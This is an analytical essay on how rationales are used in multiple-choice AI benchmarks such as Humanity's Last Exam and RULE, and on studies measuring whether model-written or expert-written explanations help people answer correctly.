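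Among the 1,832 questions that didn't pass unchanged, most of the problem statements and about half of the answers were valid, but invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. Some rationales were invalid because they argued for a wrong answer, but not all were. In mathematics, the auditors judged 65.9% of the rationales invalid but only 36.8% of the answers, so at least 29% of these questions had an invalid rationale for an answer they hadn't judged invalid.

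One faulty question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the target accepts a proposal when the same model is used as both draft and target. According to the original rationale, the answer is less than 100% of the time, because different hardware operations produce slightly different numbers. In theory the draft and target probabilities are identical, so the correct answer is exactly 100%. The rationale is plausible and the original answer depends on it, but the effect it describes is a property of the hardware, not the method.

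The audit is less clear about which faults are most common. Its summary table lists missing information as the most common fault in mathematics rationales, at 40.1%. In the text, this fault is "type 3", but in the paper's list of faults, type 3 is a step that contradicts established facts. The figure could therefore refer to missing information or to factual contradictions.

These figures do not show that GPT-4 writes better references than experts do. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder than ordinary medical exam questions, and the high share of invalid rationales comes from questions that had already failed an audit. Zhai and colleagues also required a rationale to be logically sound, which is stricter than MMedBench's two checks.

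Errors in these rationales may have survived because Humanity's Last Exam is usually graded only on the final answer, so they don't affect anyone's score. When the auditors corrected errors in questions, answers or both, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those items rose from 14% to 52%. If researchers used the original rationales as references, errors in the rationales would affect scores too.

### Rationales as answer options

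Kawabata and Sugawara used human-written rationales as the answer options in RULE because they expected these to be better than model-written ones, particularly at stating reasons that the passage leaves out. They cited Sun and colleagues, who found that a small T5 model learned more from human-written rationales than from model-written ones.

Testing a model on its own rationales would create further problems. Suppose the model's reason for choosing A is "Traffic fell by a third that month, which weakens the mayor's claim." A test-taker can match this to A by its topic without knowing that fewer cars mean fewer accidents. The test would also contain only the reasons the model produced, so it couldn't reveal the ones the model missed. False reasons are a worse problem, because the model that wrote one will probably accept it and score a point, while a better model may reject it and lose one.

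Weak rationales would also leave fewer questions in the test. RULE includes only questions with at least three rationales that passed the alignment test. If each question starts with four rationales and each passes independently 80% of the time, as the human ones did, about 82% of questions qualify. With a pass rate of 60%, only 48% would.

When a single rationale failed, "None of the above choices" replaced it. Models handle this option badly. It appears in 1,102 of RULE's subquestions and is correct in 222. With example subquestions in its prompt, InstructGPT answered 62.7% of the 1,102 correctly, but only 32.0% of those where "None" was the answer. The latter figure was 40.9% when the examples included a correct "None" and 13.7% when they didn't. As more rationales fail, the test increasingly measures whether a model will choose "None".

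Replacing only the failed human rationales with model-written ones would avoid this, but the change of author could give the answer away. Balepur and colleagues advise test makers to produce all the options in the same way. They point to HellaSwag, a commonsense test that mixes human-written answers with model-written distractors. Of all the tests they know of, models score highest on HellaSwag when they see only the options.

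RULE has a milder version of this problem, because InstructGPT wrote the subquestions and was then tested on them. This doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage. InstructGPT answered a main question and all its subquestions correctly 18.2% of the time, the best result of any model in the standard tests, compared with 17.7% for LLaMA 2 70B and 52.9% for humans.

To measure how much a model gains from having written a test's options, two models could each write a version of the test and take both. Suppose model X scores 80% on its own version and 70% on model Y's, while Y scores 78% on its own version and 68% on X's. X's scores alone could mean that its version is easier, but a difference in difficulty can't explain why each model does better on its own version. The advantage here is about 10 points for each model.

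### How much the added rationales gave away

When Kawabata and Sugawara added the human-written selective rationale to each main question, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 91.4%, a drop of about 69% in its errors.

The selective rationale always argues for the correct option, so InstructGPT could have found the answer by choosing the option that the rationale matched, without following the reasoning. Workers in the alignment test had matched 80% of the rationales to their options, although they could also see which option was correct. In principle, matching could account for the entire gain.

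The results for the other rationales make this less certain. The eliminative rationales also give the answer away, because the correct option is the only one without a rationale. InstructGPT didn't exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 66.0%. With all four rationales, every option had one, so matching alone should no longer have helped, but InstructGPT scored 89.6%. Either it used the content of the rationales, or their order or wording showed which one belonged to the correct option.

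InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.8% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, even though its prompt included human rationales as examples. The drop doesn't show that human rationales are better, because the human writers knew the correct answer and InstructGPT had to find it.

Added text may sway models even more than it swayed the readers in Palta and colleagues' study. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments for and against an answer shifted models' plausibility ratings more than people's.

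Two controls would help separate leakage from reasoning. Researchers could add a convincing rationale for a wrong option to some questions. If accuracy on those questions fell far below 72.2%, the model would be following the rationale whether or not it was right. They could also replace the selective rationale with a restatement of the correct option, such as "Traffic fell by a third that month." Any gain from that sentence would be leakage, and only a further gain from the full rationale would come from its reasoning.

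### Grading the explanation

Balepur and colleagues propose a format called Explanation MCQA, in which a model chooses an option and explains why it is right. They argue that this is closer to what people want from chatbots. They estimate that only 7.2% of the queries in one ChatGPT collection asked the model to evaluate or compare something, the skill that multiple-choice questions test.

A model's explanation can contain the right answer even when the model chooses the wrong option. In one example, the question is what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The model chooses "fuel", but its explanation describes all three as forms of energy, so the mistake was evidently in picking the option.

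They would also give partial credit for a strong defence of an answer other than the gold one, at least on subjective questions. One such question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The gold answer is "accomplished", but people found "proud" more plausible.

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal still lacks a reliable way to score the explanations. They hope to combine automatic verifiers with the methods teachers use to grade justifications. Until that works, partial credit is risky on exams where one option really is best. A persuasive case for B in the speed-camera question must contain an error or omit something, and a grader who misses the fault rewards the model for being persuasive. Model graders can't yet reliably catch such faults, since they often pass bad reasoning even for correct answers.

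In this format, rationales also give reasons only for the chosen option. Adding a reason against each of the others would test elimination, which was the weaker skill in 2023 models, but graders would have to score four explanations per question instead of one.

### Do rationales help people answer?

Researchers can measure whether explanations help readers instead of grading them. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers answer each question, read a model's rationale and answer again. The researchers used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and multiple-choice school science questions from OpenBookQA. They classified each rationale using the majority answer. The table shows the results for GPT-3.

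| Workers' majority answer | Label | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Wrong after, whatever it was before | Not useful | 25.8% | 54.2% |
| Right both times | Unsure | 53.9% | 29.7% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that only about a fifth of the rationales were useful. That count is harsh because it includes questions workers had already answered correctly, where a rationale had no error to fix. With GPT-3's rationales, workers corrected at least 44% of the answers they first got wrong on StrategyQA and at least 23% on OpenBookQA.

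The "not useful" label covers both readers whom the rationale misled and readers who were wrong all along, so the net effect of reading the rationales is unclear. On StrategyQA, the workers' accuracy was 74.2% after reading, but it could have been anywhere from 53.9% to 79.7% before. GPT-3 also wrote rationales for its own answers, which were right only 60% of the time on StrategyQA and 56% on OpenBookQA, so many of the rationales supported wrong answers.

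A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how useful its rationales were. A fine-tuned version of T5 was the most accurate of the three models tested, yet it had the largest share of "not useful" rationales on both datasets. Similarity to the human-written reference was also barely correlated with usefulness, at 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA, where 0 means no relationship. This is a further reason to doubt scores based on references.

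Useful rationales weren't always true. One rationale the researchers list as useful places the Harlem Renaissance, an early 20th-century movement, in the late 1600s. It still led readers to the correct answer, that Al Capone could have read works from that movement.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a rationale for one StrategyQA question helped people answer related ones. For example, a rationale about the acid in oranges might help with a new question about whether oranges can be bad for health. Human-written rationales helped more than any model's, but the human-written ones always supported the correct answer.

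Later studies used stronger models and show that the effect of an explanation depends on whether the model is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an explanation with the model's answer were right 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. Without an explanation, people were right less often when the model was right and more often when it was wrong.

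In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to decide which to accept.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
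| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

Arguments on both sides were the only kind of explanation that raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. This gives some support for asking models for eliminative rationales as well as selective ones. But each group had only 25 people, who made eight decisions each, so the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance.

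The most relevant comparison of human and model explanations uses law school questions and a much newer model than the 50-pair study did. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten questions each, which they cited as coming from ReClor. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong.

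| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Students' accuracy | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped more than the experts' did, even when its answer was wrong. Perhaps a bad argument written out in full is easier to reject than an unexplained answer. This is good evidence that a recent model's explanations can be more useful than human ones, though it comes from only 20 students per group and a single set of ten questions. The expert explanations came from an earlier study by other researchers, so the experts and the model had different tasks. Cohen and colleagues also didn't measure necessity or specificity, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT-5 gave better reasons or explained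 the same reasons more clearly.

The advantage doesn't extend to every task. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learning a strategy did no better with model-written explanations that a model judge had rated highly than they did by themselves. Short expert-written explanations helped learners who started out stronger, although the researchers call that finding exploratory.

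A fairer test of multiple-choice rationales would leave out the model's answer, because readers can follow an answer without considering the reason. In *Graphionale* (2026), participants answer a question, read a model's rationale without a recommended answer, and answer again. A third of the rationales come from wrong answers. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare human and model rationales for the same options, written to the same instructions, and count how many readers each one corrects and how many it misleads.
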